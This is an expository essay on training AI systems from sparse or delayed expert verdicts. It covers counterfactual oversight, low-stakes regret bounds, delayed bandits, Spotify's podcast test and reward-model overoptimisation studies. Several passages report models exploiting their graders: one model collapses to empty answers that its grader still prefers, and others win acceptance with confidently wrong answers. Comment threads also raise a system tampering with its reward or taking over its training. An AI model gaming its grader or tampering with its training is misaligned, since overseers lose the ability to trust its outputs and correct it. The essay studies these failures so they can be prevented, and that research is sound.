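Developers usually label a set of examples, train a system on them and then deploy it. *Counterfactual oversight vs. training data*, an essay on Arbital by the AI alignment researcher Paul Christiano, describes two well-known problems with this routine. The examples become less relevant as conditions change, and they may contain accidental patterns that do not hold after deployment. If the good answers in a law firm's training set happen to cite more cases, the assistant may learn to add citations instead of getting the law right.

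Christiano's remedy is to keep labelling after deployment. After the assistant answers a customer's question, a random draw determines whether the lawyer will judge that answer. The firm trains the assistant on her verdicts as they arrive. He calls this *counterfactual oversight* because the assistant should always give an answer the lawyer would rate highly if she saw it, even though she sees only a few answers.

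Choosing which answers to audit at random, after the assistant has given them, removes the mismatch between training and use. The assistant cannot predict which answers will be audited, so it cannot treat those questions differently, and the audited answers are a random sample of everything it does. If the share of tax questions doubles in March, it will also roughly double among March's audits. Christiano argues that a learner that behaves well on such training data must also behave well in use.

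That holds for averages but not for rare failures. If the lawyer finds no bad answer among 200 audits, the firm can be 95% confident that fewer than 1.5% of all answers are bad. But a mistake that occurs in one answer in 10,000 has a 98% chance of not appearing in any of the 200 audits.

Christiano expects cheaper precautions to be enough in most cases. He asked whether training on human labels could still work for very capable systems and concluded that accidental patterns and the cost of labels are unlikely to prevent it.

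Dai (2019), in *Counterfactual Oracles = online supervised learning with random selection of training episodes*, restates the proposal and adds the condition that the system's output must not influence the label. The lawyer could meet this condition by writing her own answer, which a program then compares with the assistant's. If she reads the assistant's answer before judging it, a persuasive mistake may earn a good verdict. Dai also warns that a learner may perform very badly while adjusting to new conditions. In the comments, Alex Turner objected that a capable system might tamper with the program that computes its marks. Christiano replied that the usual training method, gradient descent, does not optimise for such tampering. He saw tampering as part of the separate problem of whether training produces a system that pursues the intended goal.

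### The low-stakes bound

Random labelling keeps the audits representative but does not make the verdicts arrive sooner. After a change in the law, the assistant will keep making mistakes until the firm retrains it. Christiano (2021), in *Low Stakes Alignment*, describes such mistakes as tolerable when the situation is *low-stakes*, meaning that no small group of decisions matters much, so only average behaviour over a long period counts.

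His formal version compares the actual system with an aligned one, meaning one that acts as its developers intend. Suppose the system makes T decisions. Let Uₜ(y) be the expected total utility if the system gives output y at decision t and is aligned from then on. Two more quantities describe the stakes:

- ρ (rho) is the largest difference that a single output can make to Uₜ.
- k, the latency, is the number of rounds before a system trained on a decision can be in use. It includes both the lawyer's delay and the time needed for retraining.

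The goal is a total utility within O(ρk√T) of what an aligned system would achieve, where O(·) leaves out a constant factor. Since √T grows more slowly than T, the average loss per decision shrinks towards zero.

The argument starts with an aligned system making all T decisions, then replaces them one at a time, in order, with the actual system's decisions. Replacing decision t lowers expected utility by Uₜ(aligned output) − Uₜ(actual output), because the earlier decisions are already the actual system's and the later ones are still the aligned system's. After T replacements, the actual system has made every decision, so the T differences add up to its total expected shortfall.

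This shortfall is a form of regret, which online learning theory can bound. Christiano uses stochastic gradient descent (SGD), which adjusts a model's parameters slightly after each verdict to lower the loss. Under the right conditions, its regret is of order ρ√T for any sequence of inputs. Future questions therefore need not resemble past ones, as long as the firm keeps retraining and can tolerate the mistakes made in the meantime.

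Christiano works through the case k = 1 and expects longer delays to be much the same. But his target is very loose when the delay is long. With k = 3,000 and T = 100,000, ρk√T is about 949,000ρ, while a system that got every decision wrong would lose at most 100,000ρ. The target only becomes informative when T exceeds k², which is nine million decisions for this k.

The firm could do better by running k = 3,000 copies of the learner in rotation, so that each copy receives the verdict on its last decision before its next turn. Each copy makes T/k decisions and has regret of order ρ√(T/k), so the total regret over all k copies is of order ρ√(kT), or about 17,300ρ.

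### What the argument assumes

The proof requires developers to compute Uₜ exactly. Christiano acknowledges that they can't, because the best decision may depend on facts that nobody will learn for years. He therefore settles for a system that does as well as an aligned one in expectation, given what people know at the time. For the legal assistant, the lawyer's verdicts replace Uₜ, and the system will learn any mistake she makes consistently.

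The √T bound for SGD also requires convex losses. A convex loss is shaped like a bowl, so going downhill always leads towards the lowest point. Neural network losses are not convex. Christiano expects a similar bound to hold if SGD can easily find the aligned model, but this is a conjecture. He considers the experiments he knows of broadly consistent with it, and says he would change his mind if the evidence turned against it.

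Standard regret bounds also use one fixed comparison model, but his comparison is an aligned model that changes as the actual system becomes more capable. He suggests either extending the bounds to allow a changing comparison or using the most capable aligned model, from the end of training, as the comparison throughout.

In the comments, a reader who was summarising the post for the Alignment Newsletter objected that other simplifications might be just as clean, such as assuming that the system tries to maximise the true reward. Christiano replied that this assumption has no clear meaning when the training reward could reasonably extend to a new input in several ways. The reader came to agree that assuming low stakes was better, because that assumption is about the environment rather than the AI system, so it is harder to exploit unfairly.

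The same reader pointed out that assuming low stakes also means assuming that the system won't alter its own reward or take over its training. Christiano answered that some real problems plausibly have low stakes. If a training method creates high stakes where there were none, he counts that as a failure of the method. He conceded that Uₜ depends partly on the training procedure, so the definition still leaves some room for cheating.

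Another commenter noted that retraining moves the difficulty from the model to the training signal. The assistant can adapt to a new area of law only if the lawyer can judge answers in that area. Christiano himself describes a world with so many safeguards that no single decision can do much harm. That world could still go badly wrong through thousands of small steps that people do not understand. Audits would not help, because the experts would approve each step.

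### Auditing only a share of the decisions

Christiano's bound assumes a verdict on every decision. The following calculation, which is not in his post, extends it to a lawyer who judges a random share q of the decisions, with no proxy for the rest. Measure regret in units of ρ, and choose the other units so that no single correction to the parameters is larger than 1. The standard bound for SGD with step size η is then

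1/(2η) + (η/2) × (sum of the squared corrections).

With a verdict on every round, the sum is at most T, and the best step size gives a regret bound of √T. If the learner corrects itself only on audited rounds, it must divide each correction by q to keep the average right. The average squared correction then rises from 1 to q × (1/q)² = 1/q. This raises the sum to T/q and the regret bound to √(T/q). Since q = B/T, the bound equals T/√B, the same dependence on the audit budget as in label-efficient prediction. With 100,000 decisions and 2% of them audited, the bound rises from 316ρ to 2,236ρ.

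These figures leave out the delay. If the customers' questions do not depend on which answers the lawyer audits, a similar calculation gives a bound of order √(T(1/q + k)). Rare audits make each correction noisier, and delay makes the learner act on old parameters, but the two effects add instead of multiplying. With k = 3,000 and q = 0.02, the term 1/q is only 50. Auditing every answer instead of one in fifty would lower the bound by less than 1%, while halving the delay would lower it by 29%. In this worst case, a firm with a slow lawyer should pay for faster verdicts before paying for more of them.

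All these bounds are proportional to ρ, so they are useless if a single decision can do irreversible damage. If the worst answer costs $100, the bound of 2,236ρ is about $224,000. If one answer can make a client miss a deadline and ruin a firm worth $10 million, ρ is $10 million and the bound is $22 billion. A better proof could not fix this, because with 2% audits the lawyer will never see the fatal answer in 98% of cases and will see it too late in the rest. The firm has to stop such answers before they reach a client, for example by having the lawyer approve every message about a deadline.

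### When an early signal can replace a late loss

A firm may learn something from a customer's reaction long before the expert's verdict arrives. Suppose each customer reacts to an answer in one of five ways: accepting it, asking a follow-up question, rephrasing the original question, asking for a human or complaining. The reaction is an immediate proxy for the true loss, which the firm learns 1,000 rounds later. *Delayed Bandits* (Esposito, Masoudian et al., 2023) shows when such a signal helps a bandit learner. In its model, the learner chooses one of K arms, immediately sees one of S possible signals, and observes the loss d rounds later. The arm affects the loss only through the signal.

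If each signal has a fixed average loss, a small number of signals can save the learner most of the waiting. If an adversary can change the link between signal and loss from round to round, no algorithm can improve on the rate for a learner without signals. The rates below are for K = 10 versions, d = 1,000, S = 5 and T = 100,000, and leave out logarithms and constants.

| Link between signal and loss | Rate of regret | Example |
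|---|---|---|
| An adversary can change it | √((K + d)T) | 10,050 |
| Stable | √(KT) + min{√S(√T + d), √(dT)} | 3,940 |

The link between arm and signal does not affect these rates. The learner sees every reaction immediately, so the rates hold even if the versions' reactions change from round to round, including adversarially.

An unstable link between the reaction and the loss makes the signal useless. Suppose one version always produces the reaction "accepts" and all the others always produce "complains". The learner already knows which version it chose, so the reaction adds no information. If an adversary chooses new losses for the two reactions in each round, the learner has to wait for every loss, just as it would without the signal.

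For the stable case, Esposito and colleagues propose an algorithm called MetaBIO, which runs on top of any bandit method designed for delayed losses. On each round:

1. The bandit method picks a version, and the learner observes the customer's reaction.
2. If the learner already has at least d past losses for that reaction, it immediately gives the bandit method an estimate of the reaction's average loss.
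3. Otherwise, it waits for the actual loss and then passes on an estimate that includes it.

The estimate is deliberately a little low, to allow for chance. If customers who ask for a human have an average loss of 0.60 over 1,000 past rounds, MetaBIO passes on about 0.51, at a 95% confidence level. It has to wait in at most 2Sd rounds, or 10,000 of the 100,000 in the example, so the total waiting time falls by at least 90%.

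The learner still needs time to find out what each signal means, which accounts for the term d√S in the rate. In the example, that term is 2,236, more than half of the total. Esposito and colleagues also summarise their result with a simpler rate, √((K + min{S, d})T), which would give 1,225. This leaves out d√S, though they prove that no algorithm can avoid a term of that order. The term becomes minor only when T is well above d², which is one million rounds here. With ten million rounds, the stable link reduces the rate from about 100,500 to 19,300, a factor of five instead of two and a half.

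Esposito and colleagues' bound on expected regret has large constants. With them included, the bound is about 50,800 for the example, or about half the number of rounds.

The method is also useless when there are too many signals. If there are more signals than rounds of delay, the learner may keep seeing new signals whose losses it does not yet know. The variant MetaAdaBIO therefore ignores the signals at first and switches to MetaBIO once the accumulated delay is large compared with S × T. With the published threshold and a 95% guarantee, the learner in the example would switch after about 38,600 rounds. Esposito and colleagues used a much lower threshold in their experiments to make the switch visible.

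In simulations with four arms, three signals, 10,000 rounds and delays of 50 to 200 rounds, MetaBIO had much lower regret than the same bandit method without signals. In another test with a delay of 100 rounds, its advantage shrank as the number of signals rose from 4 to 12. With a delay of only four rounds and 14 signals, MetaBIO did worse than the method that ignored the signals, and MetaAdaBIO correctly never switched to MetaBIO.

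### When the best choice keeps changing

If conditions never change, a delay of d rounds adds only about d to the regret, since the learner waits just once before it starts learning. If the best version changes from time to time, a learner without early signals has to wait again after every change. Vernade, György and Mann (2020), in *Non-Stationary Delayed Bandits with Intermediate Observations*, studied how early signals can avoid these repeated waits. In their example, an online service recommends books. The chance that a customer downloads a book changes with its popularity, but the chance that someone who downloads it will read it stays the same.

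Their algorithm, NSD-UCRL2, estimates the link between arm and signal using only a window of recent rounds. It estimates the link between signal and reward using every reward received so far, since old rewards remain valid. It then combines the two into an optimistic estimate for each arm and picks the arm with the highest one.

With Γ changes over T rounds, any learner that ignores the signals can have a regret of order √(K(Γ + 1)T) + (Γ + 1)d, up to a maximum of T. The delay counts again after every change. For NSD-UCRL2, the upper bound is of order

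T^(2/3) × (ΓKS)^(1/3) + Sd + √(ST),

apart from logarithms, so the delay counts only once for each signal. Take the earlier example and let conditions change 99 times, or once every 1,000 rounds. By the time a loss arrives, it is out of date, and a learner without signals can lose on the order of all 100,000 rounds. The bound for NSD-UCRL2 is about 42,400.

With only nine changes, the comparison reverses. The bound for NSD-UCRL2 is about 22,200, above the lower bound of about 13,200 for learners without signals. The theory therefore guarantees an advantage only when changes are frequent compared with the delay, though this does not prove that signals do harm when changes are rarer. The firm also has to choose the window length, and the best choice depends on how many changes it expects.

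Vernade and colleagues tested the algorithm with four arms, three signals, 8,000 rounds and three changes. At delays of 100, 500 and 1,000 rounds, it had lower regret than standard bandit methods, whose regret grew in proportion to time. At the long delays, even a standard method given the exact time of each change did worse than the algorithm.

In another experiment, the signal did not fully determine the expected reward. On a share α of the rounds, the signal was random and the reward depended directly on the arm. With two arms, no delay and α = 0.1, the algorithm did about as well as a standard method. With α = 0.3, the result depended on the direct rewards. In the bad case, the algorithm kept preferring the arm with the better signals, even though that arm's average reward was 0.52 and the other's was 0.56.

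The same could happen with the legal assistant. Suppose one version writes with such confidence that customers accept its wrong answers. Its accepted answers then have a higher average loss than those of the other versions, but the learner will favour it because of the reactions it gets. This is another case of a judge whose bias differs between arms. The learner can detect it from late verdicts, but only if it compares them by version instead of just averaging them by reaction.

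### Podcast recommendations at Spotify

Spotify wants to recommend podcasts that people will keep listening to. It measures a recommendation's success by counting the days on which the user returns to the show in the 59 days after first hearing it, so a new show has no complete results for two months. In *Impatient Bandits*, McDonald, Maystre and colleagues (2023) developed an algorithm that learns from the daily listening records as they come in.

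Each record is a list of 59 zeros and ones, one for each day. In the model, each show has an average record, and individual users vary around it. The model uses older shows with complete records to estimate how much shows differ, how much users differ, and how early listening relates to later listening. For a new show, it compares the days observed so far with its predictions and updates its estimate for all 59 days.

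Suppose older shows averaged one return day in the first week and 3.5 overall, and each extra day in the first week was associated with two more days overall. If many users of a new show average 1.5 days in the first week, the estimate of its overall average rises from 3.5 to 4.5. With only a few users, the estimate rises less, because their high first-week average may be due to chance.

The algorithm chooses shows by *Thompson sampling*. For each show, it draws a random value from the range that is plausible under the model, then recommends the show with the highest draw. Shows with uncertain values sometimes get a high draw, so the algorithm keeps trying them until it has enough evidence.

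McDonald and colleagues trained the model on 200 shows from late 2021 and tested it on 200 new ones from early 2022. The data contained 8.77 million listening records. With enough users, eight days of data explained half of the variation between shows in average return days, and a month explained 95%. They then simulated 180 days of recommendations and compared four learners, all of which used Thompson sampling:

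- one that used each day's listening as it became available;
- one that waited for the complete records;
- one that tried to maximise the share of users who returned on the day after they discovered the show;
- one that received all 59 days immediately, which is impossible in practice but shows the best achievable result.

The learner that waited chose without feedback for the first two months. The one that used only the next-day signal did well for about a month, but its regret stopped falling because it had settled on shows that bring people back the next day but not for two months. The learner that used all the daily data did almost as well as the impossible one. It treated next-day listening as evidence about the final result, not as the goal, and revised its estimate as data from later days came in.

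*Impatient Bandits* (Zhang, Baldwin-McDonald and colleagues, 2025) repeated the simulation without giving the algorithm what had been learned from older shows. The algorithm then did no better than waiting for complete records. Early signals therefore saved time only because Spotify already had many complete records with which to interpret them. A firm with 200 verdicts from its lawyer would know much less about how customers' reactions relate to true quality, and it could collect that evidence only as fast as the lawyer gave verdicts.

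They also report a two-month live test with hundreds of millions of users. Spotify randomly assigned each user to one of two methods for ordering a row of podcast suggestions on the home page. Both methods multiplied the probability that a user would try a show by the number of days the user was then expected to listen over the next 60. The control method estimated those days only from users who had discovered the show at least 60 days earlier, and used a standard value for newer shows. The other method also used the incomplete records of users who had discovered the show more recently.

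The second method displayed recently released shows about as often as the control (2% more), but it chose different ones. Users tried these shows nearly 30% more often per display, and listening days per display over the next 60 days rose by more than 50%. Across all shows, listening days per display rose by 7% and listening time by more than 10%, although users tried slightly fewer new shows. Spotify later introduced the approach for all users.

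The live test isolates the value of the incomplete records, since everything else was the same for both groups. It did not test Thompson sampling, because both methods ranked shows by their estimated value and did not deliberately try uncertain ones. Zhang and colleagues explain that such exploration was not a priority for the teams running the test. Spotify also records what every listener does over the following 60 days, so it has plenty of verdicts even though they arrive late.

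## Training a language model on a proxy reward that an expert corrects at intervals

Spotify's test changed which podcasts listeners saw, but not the podcasts themselves. If a firm trains its legal assistant on the judge's marks, the assistant's answers change, and so do the errors the judge makes in marking them.

The usual training method is *reinforcement learning*. The model writes several answers to the same question, an automatic *grader* scores them, and the training program makes answers like the high-scoring ones more likely. The grader's score is the proxy reward. After enough training steps, the model often produces answers that score well but that an expert would reject, a problem called *overoptimisation*.

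Lee and colleagues (2026) recorded an extreme case in *Random Is Hard to Beat*. They trained Gemma 2B, a small language model, against Beaver 7B, a grader they had chosen as a safety signal. At the start, the model's answers to 16 prompts averaged 206 characters. After 200 training steps, the average was 59 and ten of the answers were empty. After 500 steps, all 16 were empty. The grader still rated the trained model above the original more than 70% of the time, up from 50% at the start.

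The survey *Inverse Reinforcement Learning Meets Large Language Model Post-Training* (2025) describes the standard way to measure how far a model has exploited the quirks of the grader used in training. The measure is the gap between that grader's score and the score from a separate reference grader, which Gao, Schulman and Hilton plotted as two curves in experiments in 2023.

### Why a useful grader stops being useful

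Ye and Benton (2026), in *Efficiently Aligning Language Models with Online Natural Language Feedback*, give a simple approximation for when training on a grader also raises the expert's score. The training method they use compares each answer only with other answers to the same question. An answer's *advantage* is its score minus the average of its group, so a grader that adds five points to everything does no harm. If each training step changes an answer's probability in proportion to its advantage, the expert's average score changes in proportion to

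average of (advantage under the grader × advantage under the expert).

Suppose the grader scores four stories 60, 70, 80 and 90, and the expert scores them 50, 60, 55 and 75. Subtracting each scorer's mean gives advantages of −15, −5, 5 and 15 for the grader and −10, 0, −5 and 15 for the expert. The average product of the paired advantages is 87.5. Because it is positive, a training step on the grader's scores also improves the stories by the expert's standard. After many steps, the model writes four new stories, which the grader scores 84, 86, 90 and 92 and the expert scores 62, 64, 58 and 56. The average product is now −9, so further training will raise the grader's score and lower the expert's.

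The grader can be the same in both cases. Training has already made the improvements that the grader rewards and the expert values, so the remaining differences in the grader's scores come largely from its errors.

In practice the approximation was too optimistic, usually predicting gains even while the expert's score was falling. Ye and Benton suggest that faults such as incoherence or excessive length can make quality collapse suddenly, which a calculation based on small steps will not predict.

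### The training loop

Ye and Benton tested a training loop that uses a limited number of verdicts to keep the grader useful:

1. Train the model against the grader.
2. Have the expert judge a small sample of new outputs, to see whether quality has started to fall.
3. If it has, stop and collect the expert's written feedback on fresh outputs.
4. Update the grader from that feedback and continue training.

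The loop uses the expert's verdicts to improve the grader, which affects the score of every later story. It does not use the corrected estimate because, if an expert judged a random 2% of stories, 85% of groups of eight stories would contain no verdict, and in the others a residual of −10 points would count as −500. The disadvantage of updating the grader is that it may still be biased, and the method does not limit that bias.

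They ran the loop on two tasks. In the first, Qwen3-8B, a small open model, learned to write short stories of about 1,000 words. In the second, Anthropic's Claude Haiku 4.5 learned to write plans for the best first experiment on a proposal in AI alignment research. Each model also served as its own starting grader. Stronger models took the place of the human expert, with Claude Opus 4.1 judging the stories and Claude Opus 4.5 judging the plans. For each output they judged, they wrote a detailed critique and then gave a score from 0 to 100. When Opus 4.1 graded the same story repeatedly, the scores had a standard deviation of 4 to 5 points.

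Ye and Benton also trained each model directly on the expert's scores to find out how much improvement was possible. This raised the average score by 39 points for stories and 18 for plans. The *performance gap recovered* is the share of that improvement achieved by a method that uses fewer expert scores, so a method that raises the story score by 13.65 points recovers 35%.

| Training signal | Stories (Qwen3-8B) | Research plans (Haiku 4.5) |
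|---|---|---|
| Uncorrected grader | 8% | 39% |
| Grader corrected through its prompt | up to 35%, with 50 times fewer verdicts | about 35%, with 30 times fewer |
| Grader fine-tuned on fewer verdicts | about 80%, with up to 20 times fewer | 100%, with 10 times fewer |
| Grader fine-tuned on many verdicts | 100%, with 3 times fewer | 100% |

The baseline in each case is direct training on the expert's scores. Training with the uncorrected grader still required some expert verdicts, because Ye and Benton had the expert evaluate the model every 50 to 100 steps and kept the last version before its score declined.

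The main way of correcting the grader through its prompt was a *rubric*, a written guide to what the grader should look for and how to weigh it. For stories, the rubric recovered about four times as much as the uncorrected grader. For research plans, which Haiku graded, it did no better than the original prompt, even though writing and comparing rubrics took verdicts. Haiku was already a fairly good grader of research plans, and Ye and Benton suggest that more capable models may benefit less from explicit guidance. Showing the grader the same complete examples of the expert's grading for every task was largely ineffective in both settings. Giving it different examples for each story topic recovered about 35% and used around 5,000 verdicts, but the equivalent for research plans brought no improvement.

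Fine-tuning, which changes the grader's internal parameters instead of its instructions, worked much better. It needed far fewer verdicts than direct training, but still a large number. The rubric run for stories used about 3,000 verdicts, which implies roughly 150,000 for direct training and about 7,500 for the fine-tuned run that used the fewest. If a human editor needed 15 minutes for each story, 7,500 verdicts would take 1,875 hours, or nearly a year of full-time work.

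No human expert took part, and a person's verdicts might be less consistent than a model's. Ye and Benton ran only one or two training runs per method, on two tasks. They report that runs with the same data could differ considerably, though by less than the methods differed from each other. The small gap between 35% and 39% for Haiku may therefore be chance. The 100% mark also depends partly on where Ye and Benton stopped training directly on the expert's scores. With enough of this training, the models lost variety in their output, and Ye and Benton chose the stopping point by hand. The expert's score is also a proxy for good writing, and training can overoptimise it too.

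### Where the verdicts went

In the rubric runs, only a small share of the expert's verdicts went into writing the grader's rubrics. Most were used to compare rubrics and check for overoptimisation. A strong language model wrote each rubric after reading ten outputs, along with the expert's critiques and the grader's own attempts.

For each update in the story runs, Ye and Benton generated 20 candidate rubrics and measured how well each one's scores correlated with the expert's, using up to 800 verdicts. They averaged the scores from the best three. Testing more rubrics did not require more verdicts, because every rubric could grade the same stories. But the correlations differed by only about 0.1 between rubrics. The standard error of a weak correlation is also about 0.1 with 100 independent verdicts, and about 0.035 with 800. Telling a slightly better grader from a slightly worse one therefore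 takes far more verdicts than writing either. The comparisons also used story topics from the evaluation set, which may have made the rubric results look slightly better.

The expert gave about 100 verdicts at each check, which came after every 50 training steps. At 64 stories per step, that is about one verdict for every 32 stories. Training continued unless the expert's average had fallen by more than one standard deviation since the previous check. If that means the standard deviation of the measured change, a check will give a false alarm about one time in six when quality is constant. This may be a sensible setting, because a false alarm wastes some verdicts on an unnecessary update, but Ye and Benton found that an overoptimised model is difficult to repair.

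Training statistics are a poor substitute for an expert in detecting overoptimisation. *EvalStop* (2026) compares rules for stopping training runs early. A rule that stopped runs when the training loss levelled off caught only 38% of those exploiting their grader and stopped 25% of the healthy ones, because the loss levels off at about the same point in both. A rule that used an outside evaluation stopped only 1.5% of healthy runs, and 98% of the runs it stopped were exploiting the grader. *Information-Theoretic Reward Modeling for Stable RLHF* (2025) reports better results when an automatic detector of such exploitation decided when to stop training. GPT-4 judged the outcome, so this test also had no human expert.

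In the fine-tuning runs, by contrast, Ye and Benton updated the grader at fixed intervals without first checking for a decline, so they used the expert verdicts counted in the budget to train it. The story run that used the fewest verdicts began with 3,000 and added 1,500 after every 500 steps. A small initial batch would not have been enough, because fine-tuning on few verdicts at first made the grader agree less with the expert. Its correlation with the expert rose above the starting level only with more verdicts and repeated passes over them.

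### Critiques and bare scores

Ye and Benton trained another story grader to predict only the expert's score, not the critique. It received as many verdicts as the most heavily fine-tuned grader, which began with 20,000. After every update, it agreed more closely with the expert on the model's current stories, but the model was overoptimising again within 200 steps. The grader trained on full critiques stayed reliable for much longer.

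A score of 62 gives the grader no information about whether the plot was incoherent or the ending was a cliché. Many rules can fit the same scores, including rules that reward a harmless feature that good stories happened to share. If the grader learns one of those rules, training produces stories with more of that feature. A critique that identifies the fault reduces the number of rules that fit.

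This explanation is plausible, but the experiment does not isolate it. The grader trained on critiques may have done better partly because it writes out its reasoning before giving a score, while the other grader gives a score directly. A further test shows that the expert's scores were unnecessary. Ye and Benton showed the grader the expert's critique without the score, had it grade the story, and then trained it to produce the same grading without the critique. This recovered about 80% of the gap, as much as when the grader also saw the expert's score. A human expert could therefore write comments and leave the scoring to the grader.

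### Why corrections go out of date

During training, the model's answers can move away from those the expert has judged, even if the grader stays the same. The old verdicts are still correct, but they cover fewer and fewer of the model's mistakes. In an evaluation, by contrast, the answers stay the same, so old verdicts can reveal that a judge has changed.

Ye and Benton tested this by retraining Qwen3-8B from the beginning with graders from successive updates. Near the start of training, all the graders agreed with the expert about equally well. After several hundred steps, the later graders agreed with the expert more than the earlier ones did. Training with the second or third grader closed the whole gap, but training with the first, which had learned only from the untrained model's stories, did not. An early grader can therefore look as good as a later one when tested only on early outputs.

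Rubrics were harder to update. After 350 steps, even a new rubric based on fresh feedback generally agreed with the expert less than the first rubric had at the start. The later graders also gave nearly all stories close to the maximum score, which left little difference between scores for training to use. In both settings, most of the gain from rubrics came before or with the first update.

*Reward Model Overoptimisation in Iterated RLHF* (Wolf, Kirk and Musolesi, 2025) studied repeated correction over four rounds in a smaller simulation, with eight random seeds for nearly all methods. In RLHF (reinforcement learning from human feedback), a grader learns from people's choices between pairs of answers. In this study, a grader with 7 billion parameters replaced the people and compared answers to 1,000 instructions per round. The graders used in training had 70 million or 160 million parameters.

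With one round of labels, the reference score fell below zero once the model had moved far enough from its starting point. After four rounds, it stayed positive at the same distance. Most methods gained little after the third round, and none eliminated overoptimisation.

Training each new grader on the labels from all rounds worked best, mainly because the combined set was up to four times larger than the newest set. A sample from all rounds that was no larger than the newest set did only slightly better than the newest labels alone.

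Wolf and colleagues also compared ways of starting each round. Returning to the original model and training it against the improved grader was the most reliable. A model that continued from the previous round did not recover after it had overoptimised twice. Averaging its parameters with those from its previous starting point improved the mean result but not the worst cases. Restarting takes more computing time but no extra verdicts, so it suits a project in which the expert is the main expense.

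A developer can also try to make better use of the old labels. *Off-Policy Corrected Reward Modeling for Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) retrains the grader with more weight on the old answers that the current model is likely to write. This raised the final score without new labels, but it can help only while some of the old answers resemble the new ones.

### Choosing what the expert sees

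When expert verdicts are scarce, it seems natural to use them on outputs that confuse the grader. Ye and Benton updated the grader through its prompt and compared choosing outputs at random with two other rules. The first chose outputs whose scores from the grader varied widely across ten gradings. The second chose outputs on which the grader's and the expert's advantages differed most. The second rule can't reduce the number of verdicts needed, since the expert must judge the whole pool to measure the disagreement, but it could pick the most instructive critiques for the prompt.

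Neither selection rule improved the grader's agreement with the expert, at the start or after training. Agreement differed more between two prompts made from the same examples than between the selection rules' averages. With only five to ten examples in a prompt, how a language model turned them into instructions mattered more than which examples it received.

In *Efficient Exploration at Scale* (2026), Asghari, Chute and colleagues at Google DeepMind trained a Gemma model with 9 billion parameters on choices between pairs of answers. The choices came from a grader that simulated people, which was built on the much larger Gemini 1.5 Pro and trained on real human choices. With fewer than 20,000 choices, their method matched conventional training on 200,000.

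Their method selects a pair for each prompt as follows:

1. The model writes 16 answers, which form 120 possible pairs.
2. A hundred small networks attached to the grader each predict which answer in a pair a person would choose.
3. The simulated person judges the pair on which the hundred predictions vary most.

The networks start from different random values and are trained on the same choices, so their predictions tend to agree where the data determine the answer and differ elsewhere. For one prompt asking whether a comment was positive or negative, the least informative pair of answers was "Positive." and "Positive sentiment.", and the most informative was "positive" and "Neutral."

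This selection accounts for only part of the tenfold saving. The conventional method collected all its choices on the original model's answers, trained a grader once and then trained the model. The new method updated both after every 64 choices, so the grader kept training on the model's current answers. Earlier systems that updated this frequently tended to collapse. Asghari and colleagues prevented this by adding a small positive constant, which they call an *affirmative nudge*, to every training signal. They report that frequent updating and selection each produced large gains.

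They also project that one million choices would match a billion under the conventional method. Their training data contained 200,000 prompts, so the projection extends the conventional method's curve to 5,000 times the largest amount they tested. They measured the tenfold saving, but the projected thousandfold saving depends entirely on the shape of the fitted curve.

Several differences may explain why selection helped in one study and not in the other. Asghari and colleagues selected thousands of choices and updated the grader's parameters with every one, while a prompt in Ye and Benton's experiment could hold only a few examples. A choice between two nearly identical answers contains almost no information, but the grader can learn something from a detailed critique of even an ordinary story. The studies also measured uncertainty differently. A grader that is consistently wrong will give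 the same score ten times, so repeated grading does not reveal the error. A hundred separately trained networks are more likely to disagree about kinds of answers for which there is little data.

Oh and colleagues tested a third selection rule on models with up to 7 billion parameters. The rule first picked the prompts on which the model's answers were most uncertain, then the pairs of answers with the largest difference in the scores implied by the model's own probabilities. The rule had no consistent advantage over random selection, and each cycle of selection and training took 181 seconds, compared with 9 for random selection. When GPT-5-mini judged harmlessness, Qwen3-1.7B beat its original version 85% of the time after random selection and 66% of the time after selection by the rule. The rule may have chosen many pairs whose labels were easy to predict, because a large difference in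 implied scores means that the model already strongly favours one answer.

Active selection helped when training was prone to collapse. Gemma 2B, trained with random selection against the Beaver grader, lost an average of 9.6 percentage points on standard tests of general ability because some runs collapsed. With active selection, it lost nothing. Each average comes from three runs, and the difference was much smaller for the stronger models.

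### Choosing what the biased judge sees

*Optimal Design for Active Preference Learning with Biased LLM Judges* (Du, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) considers a different selection problem, in which the firm has a separate set of trusted human labels and must choose which pairs to give to a cheap, biased judge. A pair that seems informative about human preferences may instead be informative about the judge's bias.

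Suppose the firm wants to know how much people value a citation of the relevant statute, and the judge has an unknown preference for long answers. If the answer with the citation is also longer by the same amount in every pair, the judge's choices cannot separate the two influences. If it is longer in half of the pairs and shorter in the other half, they can. For one human preference and one bias, the useful information is

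A − C²/D,

where A is the apparent information about the preference, D the information about the bias, and C measures how far the two overlap. Ignoring some common factors, the badly chosen pairs have A = C = D = 1 and provide no useful information. The balanced pairs have C = 0 and lose none. The method of Du and colleagues chooses pairs by this adjusted information and gives more weight to preferences that would change the model's behaviour.

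They tested it on archived human choices from Chatbot Arena with 17 judges. They measured regret, defined here as the difference between the behaviour implied by the learned preferences and the behaviour implied by a reference fitted to other human data. The adjusted method had 29% lower regret than the same method without the adjustment, and 59% lower regret than choosing pairs at random. Choosing the pairs with the most uncertain labels led to nearly three times the regret of random choice.

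The practical gain is less clear, because the learned preferences predicted 58.27% of held-out human choices with the adjusted method and 58.22% with random selection. Du and colleagues did not train a language model on the results. They learned the pattern of each judge's bias from 8,575 earlier comparisons with both human and judge labels, and did not count these comparisons in the budget of 32 to 512 new human labels. In a simulation with fewer earlier comparisons than new labels of each kind, the adjustment increased the error because the estimated pattern of bias was too inaccurate.

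### Many cheap labels or a few good ones

Before these studies, Mallen and Belrose (2024) asked in *Balancing Label Quantity and Quality for Scalable Elicitation* how to divide a budget between cheap, unreliable labels and expensive, correct ones. They trained Llama 3 8B to answer yes-or-no questions about text, first on the unreliable labels and then on the correct ones. A much smaller model supplied the unreliable labels at a notional price of $0.10 each, and each correct label cost $1.

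The best labels to buy depended on the budget. Buying only weak labels was best at $64 or less. A mixture did best between $256 and $512, because the firm could afford enough weak labels to teach the model most of what they contained but too few correct ones to rely on alone. Correct labels alone were best from $1,024. These boundaries are approximate, since in a comparison on three of the tasks, a set with 30% weak labels still did best at $1,025.

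With a budget of $257, the best mixture in that comparison contained about 1,220 weak labels and 135 correct ones, and the model reached 77% accuracy. Buying correct labels for the questions where its predictions were least certain raised accuracy to 79%, a gain about as large as the variation between runs. At most other budgets, choosing questions this way did not help. Larger models needed fewer correct labels, and GPT-4o mini reached 92% on a test of general knowledge with ten examples, the minimum for training it.

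*Labels or Preferences?* (Dong, Hou and colleagues, 2026) studies a similar division for statistical estimates. An expert can give the true value for an item or, more cheaply, say which of two AI predictions is closer to it. The paper shows that without some true values, the estimate does not converge to the right answer. The comparisons are worth buying only if they provide enough information for their price.

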